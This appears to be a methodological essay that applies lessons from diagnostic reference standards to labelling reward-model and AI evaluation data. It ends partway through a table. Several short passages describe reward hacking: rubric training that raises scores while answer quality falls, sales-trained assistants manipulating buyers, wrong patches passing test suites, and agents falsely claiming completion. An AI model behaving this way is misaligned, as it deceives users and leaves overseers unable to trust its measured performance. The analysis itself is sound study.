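Some information is lost even when every case stays in the dataset, because a panel that is 58% sure of a diagnosis and one that is 99% sure both record a yes. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, simulated how this affects an accuracy study. Their simulated panel calculates the correct probability of disease from the results of several imperfect tests and labels every patient above 50% as diseased. In the base case, the panel has four tests, each with 70% sensitivity and specificity, and a fifth of the patients have the disease.

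The panel records a patient with three positive results out of four as ill, although the chance of illness is 58%, and a patient with two as not ill, although the chance is 20%. If an index test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and its errors are independent of the panel's tests, the arithmetic for this base case gives a measured sensitivity of 60% and a measured specificity of 75%. The test looks much worse than it is, even though the panel drew the best possible conclusion from its evidence.

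The full study, *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019), found that the size and direction of the error depend on the panel's evidence, the prevalence of the disease and the accuracy of the index test. The conference report recommends that researchers consider asking panels for probabilities, but the later paper says that empirical studies still have to show whether this reduces the bias.

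The measured sensitivity also depends on how researchers analyse the probabilities. In the base case, counting a patient with a 58% probability as 0.58 of an ill patient and 0.42 of a healthy one would lower the measured sensitivity to about 50%, which is lower than with forced labels. A better method is to plot how often the index test is positive at each level of probability and extend the line to 100%. This would recover the true sensitivity of 80% if the panel's probabilities are accurate and the index test errs independently.

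### Soft labels, ties and strength of preference

For reward models, the equivalent of a probability is a soft label, which records the share p of annotators who preferred response A. If d is A's lead in score, the training loss for the pair becomes

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The best-fitting lead is again log(p / (1 − p)), so a two-to-one vote gives a lead of 0.7 points and an even split gives none. A unanimous vote has no finite best-fitting lead, even though three people agreeing is only weak evidence that everyone would. One remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which turns a three-to-nothing vote into 80% and a two-to-one vote into 60%.

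Training on every annotator's label separately gives the same loss as training on soft labels, apart from a constant factor. The all-labels row in the *CharacterFlywheel* table is therefore effectively a test of soft labels, and they predicted unanimous preferences no better than single labels did. The main advantage of soft labels should be a more realistic gap between scores, which accuracy does not measure. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a reward model on pairs with several annotations to predict both a score and its uncertainty. Ma and colleagues also predict both, but they first remove most of the disagreement from their data.

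Annotators can also record their own uncertainty. A tie option lets them avoid inventing a preference, and a tie can enter the formula above with p set to 50%. Strength of preference is informative because weak preferences are less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether users like responses that draw on their personal history, and had ten participants judge 75 of the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. The difference could be chance in a sample this small, but it is in the expected direction. The study dropped ties and slight preferences from its main dataset, which left 291 of 821 judgements. Giving those judgements less weight instead would have preserved more information.

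### Is disagreement noise or signal?

These methods can record a disagreement without explaining it. Dissenting votes are measurement error if the annotators were tired, were careless or lacked information, but not if they wanted different things.

The repeated judgements are good evidence for measurement error, because people's values are unlikely to change within three days. Participants chose the same response only 68% of the time overall. If every change was a full reversal and all pairs were equally difficult, a person departs from their own usual choice about one time in five. Two people with identical tastes who were equally inconsistent would also agree only 68% of the time. The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 73% of the time on a different task, so that much disagreement can arise without any difference in values.

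Random error cannot explain disagreements that follow a pattern. If experts consistently prefer one kind of answer and crowd workers another, collecting more labels will make the difference clearer. A majority vote then underrepresents the minority's preference rather than correcting mistakes. Suppose 60% of users prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A panel of three random users favours the brief answer 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so 98% of the time. The larger panel is a better guide to what most users want, but its labels contain almost no sign that 40% of users prefer detailed answers.

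*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to accommodate both explanations. It filters out what it considers verifiable annotation errors and learns a range of possible scores from the remaining disagreements. For example, two annotators may both prefer the first response, but one rates the second as normal and the other rates it as bad. This works for questions with a correct order, but a model that fixes the order cannot represent both views when people legitimately prefer opposite responses.

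Better evidence could in principle settle a medical panel's disagreement over a diagnosis. Developers can similarly test disagreements between annotators by giving the annotators more time or better evidence. Disagreements that then disappear were probably errors, while those that persist and divide the same groups of people probably reflect different preferences. The test requires several labels for each pair and a record of who gave them. Jha tried to include two more datasets in the comparison of experts and crowd workers but could use neither, because one had no items judged by more than one person and the other was published with only combined scores.

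## Do discussion and adjudication give better labels than a vote?

When two raters outvote a third, the third may be the only one who noticed an invented citation. In a discussion, that rater can point it out, and the other two will probably change their labels. But raters also change their labels because a colleague is senior or stubborn, or because everyone wants to finish. The final label looks the same either way, so agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the labels improved.

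### How a labelling team would run each procedure

Suppose a team has to decide whether each of a chatbot's medical answers contains a factual error. A consensus panel would discuss every answer. Members of a staged panel would first label the answers privately, then discuss only those they disagreed on. If two raters labeled each answer privately instead, a tiebreaker would decide the ones they disagreed on.

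*Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014) describes a staged panel that a labelling team could copy. Three specialists diagnosed 11 patients from a memory clinic. Each filled in a web form alone, giving diagnoses and a level of certainty, and the investigators then locked the answers. Two researchers compared the forms, and the specialists met to discuss every case with a disagreement. At the meeting, they saw the same clinical information as before and a summary of everyone's answers. A facilitator made sure that all three gave their views and reasons.

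A specialist took about 6 minutes to assess a case alone, and the panel took almost 9 minutes to discuss a disputed one. With three specialists, the private assessments take about 18 minutes of expert time per case, and a discussion takes another 26. If the specialists disagree on a quarter of cases, a panel that discusses only those cases needs about 25 minutes of expert time per case on average, compared with 44 if it discusses every case.

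Bringing in a third person only to break ties takes fewer labels than a three-person vote. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, pairs of ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina without seeing each other's grades. A third person graded the photographs on which they differed, and the investigators took the median grade. For a yes-or-no label, this is a majority vote of three in which the third person skips the cases on which the first two agree. If each person is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, both methods are 84% accurate, but the tiebreaker method needs an average of 2.4 labels per case instead of three.

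The tiebreaker has to know more than the first two raters, or see better evidence, to beat a vote. A tiebreaker who is right on 95% of the disputed cases raises overall accuracy to 92%. A perfect one would raise it only to 94%, because the first two raters agree on the wrong label in 6% of cases and nobody reviews those. The procedure is even riskier if one of the two raters is the reward model under test. Medical researchers call this version discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts usually advise against it because it gives biased estimates.

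The team also needs a rule for disputes that discussion doesn't settle. Only 36% of the studies reviewed in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* reported how the panel handled disagreements. Some took a majority vote, some called in another expert, and one recorded the disease as absent. For the chatbot answers, that last rule would turn every unresolved dispute into a label of "no error".

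### Agreement without better evidence

The three memory specialists agreed on 52% of the questions behind the reference diagnoses before their meeting and 94% afterwards. But their average confidence stayed at 85%, and only one of the three thought the information was sufficient for a diagnosis.

Some of the new agreement came from clarifying the question. The specialists discussed how much change should count as decline, and their agreement on whether patients had declined rose from 36% to 91%. Some came from the scoring, because the investigators counted a diagnosis of mixed Alzheimer's and vascular disease as either one. All the specialists felt able to speak, although one thought they had not contributed equally. With 11 patients these figures are rough, but they show several ways agreement can rise without new evidence about the patient.

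Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) warn in *The LEADING guideline*, a reporting checklist for expert panels, that using a panel does not guarantee a valid result. The same caution applies to AI labels. In DeepResearch RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, discussion raised agreement from 63% to about 85%. Agreement could rise like this because discussion exposed mistakes, or because junior annotators gave way to a senior one. Keeping each annotator's private labels from before the discussion helps to distinguish these explanations. If most changes are towards the labels of one person who is no more accurate than the others on items with known answers, that person is probably dominating the discussion.

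Repeated discussion also changes how people label later cases. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two eye doctors reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.91 on disease severity after eight consensus meetings, though their measurements of how much of the retina had lost its blood supply still agreed only moderately. These shared habits are useful if the team writes them down, because otherwise a new annotator or a reader of the dataset can't know what the labels mean.

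Anonymous written discussion protects against dominant panel members. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), panels of three radiologists settled disagreements through a website. In each round, the radiologists took turns in random order to relabel the image and leave comments, which the others could read without knowing who wrote them. The panels resolved 88% of disagreements within two rounds, and the three radiologists didn't have to be available at the same time.

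Anonymity hides seniority, but a radiologist can still see that the other two disagree with them. In one case, a majority vote would have recorded a heart as normal, but the lone dissenter measured its width relative to the chest and convinced the other two that it was enlarged.

### What a vote missed in photographs of the retina

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues measured how far labels from a vote differ from labels reached by discussion in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017). Three retina specialists separately graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached agreement. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion. The table compares each set of grades with the specialists' adjudicated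 label, for moderate or worse disease.

| Grades | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Single retina specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Single ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The specialists' vote missed 25 of the 210 photographs that they later agreed showed moderate or worse disease, and graded 22 of those 25 as free of disease. Small lesions are easy to overlook. A specialist who reviewed 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' vote and the adjudicated label attributed 69 to missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and 39 to confusion over image artefacts such as dust spots.

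This comparison favours the adjudicated label, which would score 100% against itself. The table therefore can't show cases where the vote was right and the discussion led the panel to the wrong label. It also can't show lesions that all three specialists missed, because they discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on.

An experiment with image resolution gives better evidence for the adjudicated labels. A microaneurysm covers at most about one pixel in the smallest images that Krause and colleagues used, and about seven in the largest. They measured their algorithm by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random diseased photograph above a random healthy one. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated labels, but by only about 1% against the specialists' vote.

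Sharper images helped the algorithm predict the adjudicated labels, which should not have happened if discussion had produced only arbitrary agreement. The adjudicated labels therefore probably contained real information about small lesions that the vote had lost. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers also tuned the algorithm on labels from the same adjudication procedure. Developers who relied on the vote would have seen little reason to use sharper images. This suggests that a reward model that learns to catch subtle bugs could look no better than its predecessor if the voters who labelled the test set missed those bugs.

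The discussions also showed that the specialists had applied different rules. When judging swelling at the centre of the retina, some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol specified one. A vote would have combined answers based on different rules without anyone noticing.

### Where to spend expert time

Krause and colleagues had adjudicated labels for only 3,737 of their development photographs, which they used to choose the image resolution, the network design and the cut-offs. They trained the algorithm on the other 1.67 million, which had cheaper labels from screening graders or from ophthalmologists working alone. They had it predict these two kinds of label separately, so they did not have to treat them as equivalent.

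This suggests that developers should spend expert time first on the labels used to choose between reward models and to test them. One random error among a million training labels has little effect, but errors in a small test set can lead developers to choose the wrong model. But the study doesn't show how much the adjudicated labels contributed, because Krause and colleagues enlarged the training set and changed the network at the same time. They also did not try training on adjudicated labels.

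Careful tuning also can't correct an error that most of the training labels share. An excellent test set will reveal the error and identify the least bad model, but fixing the error requires relabelling the kind of training pairs in which it occurs.

### Would another panel give the same label?

Labels are reproducible if another panel would give the same ones, and accurate if they are right. If two panels disagree on 20% of yes-or-no cases, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%. But even perfect agreement doesn't limit the error rate, because both panels may make the same mistakes.

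Duggan and colleagues tested reproducibility with two panels that had no contact with each other, as *Eustachian tube dysfunction* did with its 20 shared patients. They selected 1,100 chest radiographs and, for each one, drew two panels of three from separate groups of radiologists. The table uses Krippendorff's α to show the agreement between two individuals, and then between two panels for different ways of combining the panels' readings. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

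| Finding | Two individuals | Two majority votes | Two any-of-three rules | Two adjudicated panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

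Votes gave better labels than individual radiologists for every finding. Adjudication did better than the vote for oedema and fractures, almost the same for enlarged hearts, airspace opacity and collapsed lungs, and worse for nodules. Radiologists in doubt could answer "hedge" instead of "present" or "absent", and the analysis counted every hedge as "present". One panel hedged more often after discussion, which partly explains the worse result for nodules.

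Discussion can also make two panels confident in opposite answers. On one radiograph, some radiologists in each panel saw a possible collapsed lung and others did not. After discussion, one panel agreed that there was a collapsed lung and the other agreed that there was not. Either panel alone would have reported a consensus, and only comparing the two shows that the label depended on who was in the discussion.

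Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans or later outcomes to show which panel was right, so their study measures only reproducibility. AI developers can run the same check by sending a sample of responses to two separate groups of annotators. They would learn how much a label depends on the group, which they can't learn from agreement within one group.

### Overlooking a problem, drawing the line and naming it

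How much discussion helps depends on why people disagree. Duggan and colleagues distinguish errors of detection, threshold and classification. The table adds counterparts in response labelling, inferred from the medical cases.

| Source of disagreement | Chest radiograph | Chatbot response | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: some raters overlook a problem | A faint rib fracture | An invented citation or a rare bug | Check every objection, even from one rater |
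| Threshold: raters see it but draw the line differently | Slight signs of fluid that may be normal | An omission that may be too minor to count | Agree on a written definition with examples |
| Classification: raters see it but name it differently | A cloudy area that may be infection or fluid | A joke that may be satire or harassment | Get better evidence, or vote if there is none |

Radiologists disagreed about fractures mostly because some had missed them, and once one radiologist pointed a fracture out, the others almost always accepted it. The any-of-three rule therefore worked as well as discussion for fractures, with much less work. It did badly for airspace opacity, where a single objection was often a matter of interpretation. When annotators label model responses, one annotator's claim that a citation doesn't exist should usually be checked, but one annotator's view that the tone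 is slightly cold should not decide the label alone.

Disputes about oedema were mostly about how severe it had to be to count, and the panels usually settled them as "absent". Discussion helped the panels apply a similar threshold, but a clear definition at the start might have done the same with less effort. The study had already limited the category to at least moderate oedema because its preliminary data showed so much disagreement about mild cases.

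Readers in one panel disagreed 51 times about whether a cloudy area was an opacity or oedema. In 15 of those disputes, they concluded after discussion that the patient had both. A vote between the two options would have missed one. Raters who disagree about whether a response is inaccurate or unhelpful may have the same problem, and separate labels for accuracy and helpfulness would solve it.

These categories don't fully predict when discussion helps. Duggan and colleagues also class enlarged hearts as a threshold problem, yet discussion raised agreement on them by only 0.02. The pattern comes from six findings, so it is a reasonable guide to designing a labelling procedure, but developers should still test it on their own data.

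### Errors that first-pass annotators miss

Errors in long chatbot answers are hard to detect because one wrong phrase can sit among many correct sentences. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured how much people miss. For their dataset, MDHJudgments, they collected 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first judged the answers section by section. An LLM judge then searched the same sections for errors.

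The researchers sent 834 sections to adjudicators, nearly all because the annotators disagreed with each other or with the LLM judge. Medical experts judged each section from their training, and fact checkers separately looked for published evidence. Both groups first judged each section alone, then read the objections others had raised.

A single first-pass annotator caught 21% of the errors recorded in the reference labels that used medical experts, and 20% of those in the labels that used fact checkers. The annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections. Only 2% of the LLM judge's objections were correct when scored against the unanimous first-pass labels, compared with 90% against the adjudicated labels. Developers who trusted the first-pass labels would have rejected a useful judge because it seemed to raise false alarms.

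Earlier annotators had probably overlooked only some of the errors that the adjudicators reported. The adjudicators also counted missing information and faulty citations, which the first-pass instructions mostly left out. The objections may also have swayed them. Medical experts found an error in 65% of their judgements before reading the objections and in 85% afterwards. In more than half of the changed judgements, they had first said they needed to do research, but in the rest they had seen no error. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a convincing but wrong comment could have undue influence. Developers could measure this risk by adding invented objections to sound sections and counting how often adjudicators accept them.

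The same method found similar gaps in MedExpert, an existing dataset of annotated medical answers. The LLM judge flagged 65 sections that the original annotators had left unmarked, and medical experts confirmed an error in 51 of them. The original instructions may not have covered some of these errors, so this is evidence of missing labels but not a fair audit of the dataset.

### How 81% agreement can be close to chance

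Cecil and Freedman had two adjudicators from the same group judge some of the sections. Medical experts agreed on 81% of 114 sections, and fact checkers agreed on 67% of 203. But α was only 0.05 for the medical experts and, calculated from the counts, about 0.15 for the fact checkers.

The two results are compatible because the adjudicators found errors in most sections. The medical experts said "error" in 89% of their judgements. If two people said "error" at random 89% of the time, they would both say it for 79% of sections and both say "no error" for about 1%, so they would agree on 80%. The experts agreed on 81%, barely more than chance. The fact checkers said "error" in 74% of their judgements, so they would agree on 62% of sections by chance, and they agreed on 67%.

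Accurate adjudicators can still have a low α when most sections contain errors. Suppose two adjudicators each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and err independently. They agree on 82% of cases regardless of how many sections contain errors, but α is 0.64 if half of them do and 0.39 if nine in ten do. The high share of errors therefore explains part of the low α, but the medical experts' α of 0.05 is lower than this example would predict. They agreed on "no error" for only two of the 114 sections, so the study gives little evidence that they could recognise a sound section when someone had raised an objection to it.

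The adjudicators are more useful for estimating how common errors are than for labelling individual sections. Medical experts found errors in 83% of the 834 sections and fact checkers in 71%, so both groups found some basis for most of the objections. But a reward model learns from individual labels, so it matters which sections are sound. Developers who plan to train on such labels should keep the adjudicators' disagreements and have more than one adjudicator judge the most important sections.

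### Written reasons and senior reviewers

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a staged design with new adjudicators to build a test set for AI judges that decide whether a computer-using agent has completed its task. Three annotators separately read the full record of each run, including every screenshot, and wrote down the reasons for their verdicts. If all three agreed, the verdict was final. Otherwise two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided.

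The written reasons gave the reviewers specific claims to check. If an annotator writes "the file was never saved", the reviewers can test that against the screenshots. They would learn only that someone objected from a bare vote of "fail". Writing reasons may also discourage careless verdicts.

The annotators were unanimous on 75% of 1,128 runs, and the other 282 went to the senior reviewers. The team discarded 109 runs with quality problems, which left 1,019. Any two annotators agreed 83% of the time, almost the same figure as for the medical experts in MDHJudgments. But the final set was 43% successes and 57% failures, so chance agreement would be only about 51%, which gives an α of roughly 0.66. (Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" α of 0.80.) Agreement was therefore much further above chance here than in MDHJudgments, even though the raw rates were similar.

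Adjudication did not remove every error. When senior reviewers re-examined 373 runs for a harder subset, they found that 18, or about 5%, had the wrong label. These runs were unusually difficult, so the error rate in the whole set is probably lower. Adjudication also misses mistakes that all three annotators make, because those runs never reach the senior reviewers. This may happen when an agent wrongly claims to have finished. Sun and colleagues found that AI judges often believe such claims, and that some of these runs briefly fooled the human annotators too. Sending the senior reviewers a random sample of unanimous runs would show how often all three annotators are wrong.

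The annotation took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each run in the final set. Sun and colleagues could not spend that much time labelling training data, so they divided the work much as Krause and colleagues had. They used human labels for testing and trained on nearly 100,000 samples that several AI judges had labelled with high agreement. After this training, a small model's accuracy on the human labels rose from 77% to 86%. This result supports spending human time on the test set first, but it doesn't show whether human training labels would have worked better.

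### Rubrics as composite reference standards

Annotators can miss errors even when they rate a whole response carefully. In MDHJudgments, most of the longer answers that annotators rated fully accurate overall contained at least one section with an error. One remedy is to ask annotators a list of specific questions and combine their replies by a fixed rule, as a composite reference standard combines the results of medical tests.

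*Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis*, a study of tests for a parasitic infection, counted a patient as infected if microscopy was positive or if at least two of the three tests under evaluation were positive. This rule gives the same result from the same findings no matter who applies it, but it risks incorporation bias because the tests under evaluation help determine who counts as infected. *Addressing the need for economic modelling when designing and reporting* therefore asks researchers to state when they use an imperfect standard of this kind and how they deal with its limitations.

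The counterpart for reward labels is a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or an LLM judge marks as met or unmet. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models, guided by reference answers, to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each prompt. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), people wrote an average of 10 criteria for each general prompt and 18 for each expert problem in science and mathematics. The simplest way to combine the criteria is to add the weights of those that a response meets and divide by the total weight.

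The rule for combining criteria can matter as much as the criteria themselves. Suppose a rubric for a medical answer gives 5 points for the right dose, 5 for a warning about drug interactions, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 1 for plain language. An answer with a dangerous dose that meets every other criterion scores 9 out of 14. An answer with the right dose and advice on when to see a doctor, but nothing else, scores 8. Making the right dose a requirement would prevent the dangerous answer from scoring higher. But requirements magnify marking errors. If a response meets five requirements and a judge marks each one correctly 90% of the time, the response passes all five only 59% of the time.

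A rubric reduces detection errors by telling raters what to look for, and it reduces threshold errors if its criteria are precise. It doesn't remove the need for expertise. In *Rubricon* (2026), non-experts marked 367 criteria from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, and agreed with expert labels on 64% of them (kappa 0.28), when chance agreement was about 50%. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, agreed with the experts on 72.5% (kappa 0.46). In *RubricHub* (2026), the kappa between people and language models on 940 criteria ranged from 0.58 for a small model to 0.74 for a larger one.

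These figures compare non-experts with experts, or models with people. They don't show how often two experts would mark the same criterion alike, which a developer needs to know before treating an expert's mark as the truth. *RAR^2* (2026) uses a stricter reference standard, in which experts can mark a criterion as pass, fail or drop, and a third expert settles disagreements. An item dropped by its automatic method stays in the agreement figure and counts as agreement only if the experts dropped it too, so the method can't improve its score by discarding difficult items.

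Even perfect agreement on every criterion would show only that the rubric is reproducible. If the rubric omits drug interactions, every rater will overlook them. Training on the rubric can then raise a model's score without improving its answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a model on rubrics raised its rubric coverage by 5.5 points, while its score on physicians' criteria fell by 28.1 points. With a second LLM judge from the same family as the training judge, the gain in coverage was larger and the fall was only 8.2 points.

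The two judges also disagreed more after training. The share of all the physicians' criteria that the judge from the training family considered met and the other judge considered unmet rose from 27.5% to between 44% and 46%. Training had apparently moved the model towards responses that satisfied the first judge but not the other. Developers can check for this by asking experts to grade some of the trained model's responses without the rubric, then seeing whether the responses that gained the most points also became better answers.

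## When can a later outcome replace human judgement?

An outside check can sometimes reveal an error that every judge has overlooked, which neither a vote nor a discussion can do. For example, doctors may follow a doubtful scan with a biopsy, and developers may run the code in a response. Labels from such checks are outcome-verified. They can replace human judgement if the check is more accurate than the judges and measures what the developer cares about, but a check may fail either condition.

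### How doctors verify a diagnosis

Doctors can check a diagnosis by examining tissue from a biopsy, looking at the organ during surgery, using a more detailed imaging method, or waiting to see whether the disease develops. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study in which two radiologists looked for bladder tumours on CT scans. The reference standard was an examination with a camera inside the bladder. The radiologists read the scans before that examination, so its findings could not influence them.

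These checks can also be wrong. A biopsy can sample healthy tissue beside a tumour, and a correct scan is then counted as a false positive. Pavlou and colleagues also discuss a study of chest CT for COVID-19 that reported a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of only 25%. The reference standard was a single laboratory test for the virus, which can be negative early in the disease, so some of the apparent false positives on CT were probably real infections, as the investigators acknowledged.

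Follow-up is useful when a direct check would be too risky or invasive. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* discusses a stool test for inflammatory bowel disease in children. The investigators thought it unethical to perform endoscopies on children who were unlikely to be ill, so they followed those children for a year. A year of follow-up can miss some cases, but it can reveal mild disease that an early endoscopy would have missed.

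### What the radiologists and the algorithm both missed

*Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the reference standard changes an algorithm's score. Kim and colleagues ran a commercial algorithm on radiographs from 5,887 people who had attended health screening and had a chest CT within a month. Three radiologists, using mainly the CT scans, found abnormalities that needed attention in 618 people. Three other radiologists then read the radiographs of those 618. An abnormality counted as visible if at least one of these readers reported it, and as clearly visible if all three did.

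| Reference standard | People counted as abnormal | Algorithm's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 618 | 0.77 |
| Visible on the radiograph | 405 | 0.84 |
| Clearly visible on the radiograph | 227 | 0.87 |

The algorithm gave the same outputs each time. Its AUC rose because the second and third standards counted people with hard-to-see abnormalities as normal.

The published sensitivities show that the algorithm flagged 96 of the 213 people whose abnormalities all three readers missed, and passed the other 117. If the readers' labels are the reference standard, the 96 flags count as false alarms and the 117 passes as correct, but using CT as the standard reverses both results. Without CT, nobody would have known about the 117 misses, however carefully the readers voted or discussed, because judges who see only what the model saw cannot reveal what both of them miss.

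The algorithm flagged 45% of these 213 people and 26% of those with a normal CT, so it had probably detected some real signs that the readers overlooked, though some flags may have been for unrelated marks on the image. The choice of standard mattered less at one of the three hospitals, where the AUC rose only from 0.71 to 0.75. That hospital had more abnormalities that the algorithm was not designed to find.

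The same problem probably affects reward models when annotators label code without running it, although this is an inference from the medical result.

CT is not always the fairest standard, because some abnormalities leave no trace on a radiograph. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) used CT to confirm that an abnormality was present, then asked radiologists whether it was reasonably identifiable on the radiograph. The main analysis counted only identifiable abnormalities as positive. This measures how well an algorithm reads radiographs, whereas using CT alone would measure how much disease it misses, including disease the radiograph doesn't show.

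Developers could likewise separate the bugs a careful reader could find from those that appear only when the code runs. They could use the first group to test whether a reward model reads code well. But all the bugs matter when developers decide whether to train a policy with the model, because the policy earns the same reward for a bug the model misses whether or not a careful reader could have found it.

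### When the condition changes before the check

The EQUATOR Network's *22. Time interval*, a guide to one item on the STARD checklist, warns that a condition can improve or worsen between the index test and the reference standard. A heart study and a multiple sclerosis review show how this happens.

*Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion*, a 2026 review, compares two studies of a heart-tracing pattern that can indicate a blocked artery. In one study, doctors examined the arteries immediately and found a blockage in every patient with the pattern, while in the other they examined them within 24 hours and found one in only 60%. Some arteries had probably reopened before the examination, although the review notes that other differences between the studies may have contributed. Basar and colleagues reduced the risk of a condition changing before the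 CT by requiring the scan within two days for conditions that change quickly, such as fluid around the lungs, and within 14 days for the others.

Follow-up that is too short causes errors when the disease takes time to become apparent. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of MRI for early multiple sclerosis, in which follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity.

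In an invented example, 100 of 200 patients have the disease, but it becomes obvious within a year in only 60 of them. MRI is positive in 57 of those 60, in 28 of the 40 slower cases and in 10 of the 100 healthy patients. Its true sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 90%. A one-year study would count the 40 slower cases as healthy and report a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 73%.

Labels for AI responses can go out of date in the same way. An assistant may correctly name the cheapest flight on Monday and fail a check on Friday because the price has changed. If a coding agent introduces a fault that appears only under heavy traffic, a check after one quiet day would label its work correct.

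### When the prediction changes the outcome

After treatment, the outcome may also no longer reflect the condition that the test detected. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* lists treatment begun before a test among the events that can make its result unreliable. Basar and colleagues excluded 26 patients who had surgery, moved to intensive care or had a similar major event between the radiograph and the CT. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* adds that accuracy can be biased if the delay between tests differs systematically for patients with positive and negative results.

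Later outcomes are least reliable as labels when people act on the results of the test being evaluated. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 100 code changes, all of which would crash the product, and engineers repair 80 of them before release. The logs would show 20 crashes. A developer who used crashes as labels would conclude that the reviewer was right only 20% of the time, and training on those labels would discourage useful warnings. The developer could avoid this by recording which warnings engineers acted on, or by running the original code in a test environment.

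### When the outcome measures something else

*An algorithm for the classification of study designs* distinguishes diagnosis of a patient's present state from prognosis of a future one. A diagnostic study needs a short interval between the index test and the reference standard, while a prognostic study needs one long enough for the outcome to occur. Developers face a similar choice when they label advice. They can judge whether it was sound when the assistant gave it or whether it turned out well.

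A later outcome doesn't always show whether a decision was good, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. Suppose treatment A works for 90% of patients and treatment B for 80%. If a developer compares one patient on A with one on B, only A works in 18% of comparisons and only B works in 8%. B, the worse treatment, therefore wins 31% of the comparisons that have a winner. These errors are random, so collecting many outcomes would still show that A is better.

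More data doesn't help when the labels record the outcome accurately but the developer wanted something else. An AI shop assistant trained on completed sales may learn to talk people into buying, and a maths model trained on final answers can earn full reward for a lucky guess.

### Tests, answer keys and proof checkers

The most common outcome checks in AI training are verifiers, which take little enough compute to run on every response. They include test suites, programs that match final answers, and proof checkers, which test every step of a formal proof. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and how they affect training.

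When answer matchers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. On mathematics questions, the matchers in the survey rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers but accepted very few wrong ones. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. The usual causes are differences in formatting and notation, such as 1/2 instead of 0.5.

Developers can measure these errors without human labels. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a correct answer without changing its meaning and checks whether the verifier still accepts it. A rejection is a false negative. If a rewrite does change the meaning and the verifier accepts it, that is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 54% and 95% of the rewrites that kept the meaning, so a model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the verifier's settings.

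When test suites err, they more often accept wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover every input. In one audit in the survey, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Writing more tests can create the opposite error of rejecting correct programs. Repair tests written by language models were defective 62% of the time and rejected the correct patch.

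Proof checkers are the most reliable of the three at their narrow task. Lean, a widely used one, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. But it can't certify that the statement expresses the problem the developer had in mind, so someone still has to check that.

### How much signal an imperfect verifier leaves

A verifier's errors have two rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. The Youden index, which medical researchers also use to summarise diagnostic tests, combines them:

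J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones has a negative J. The table gives J for three verifiers, calculated from error rates that Gupta and Joshi report.

| Verifier | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
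| Rule-based answer matcher on MATH-500, a set of maths problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
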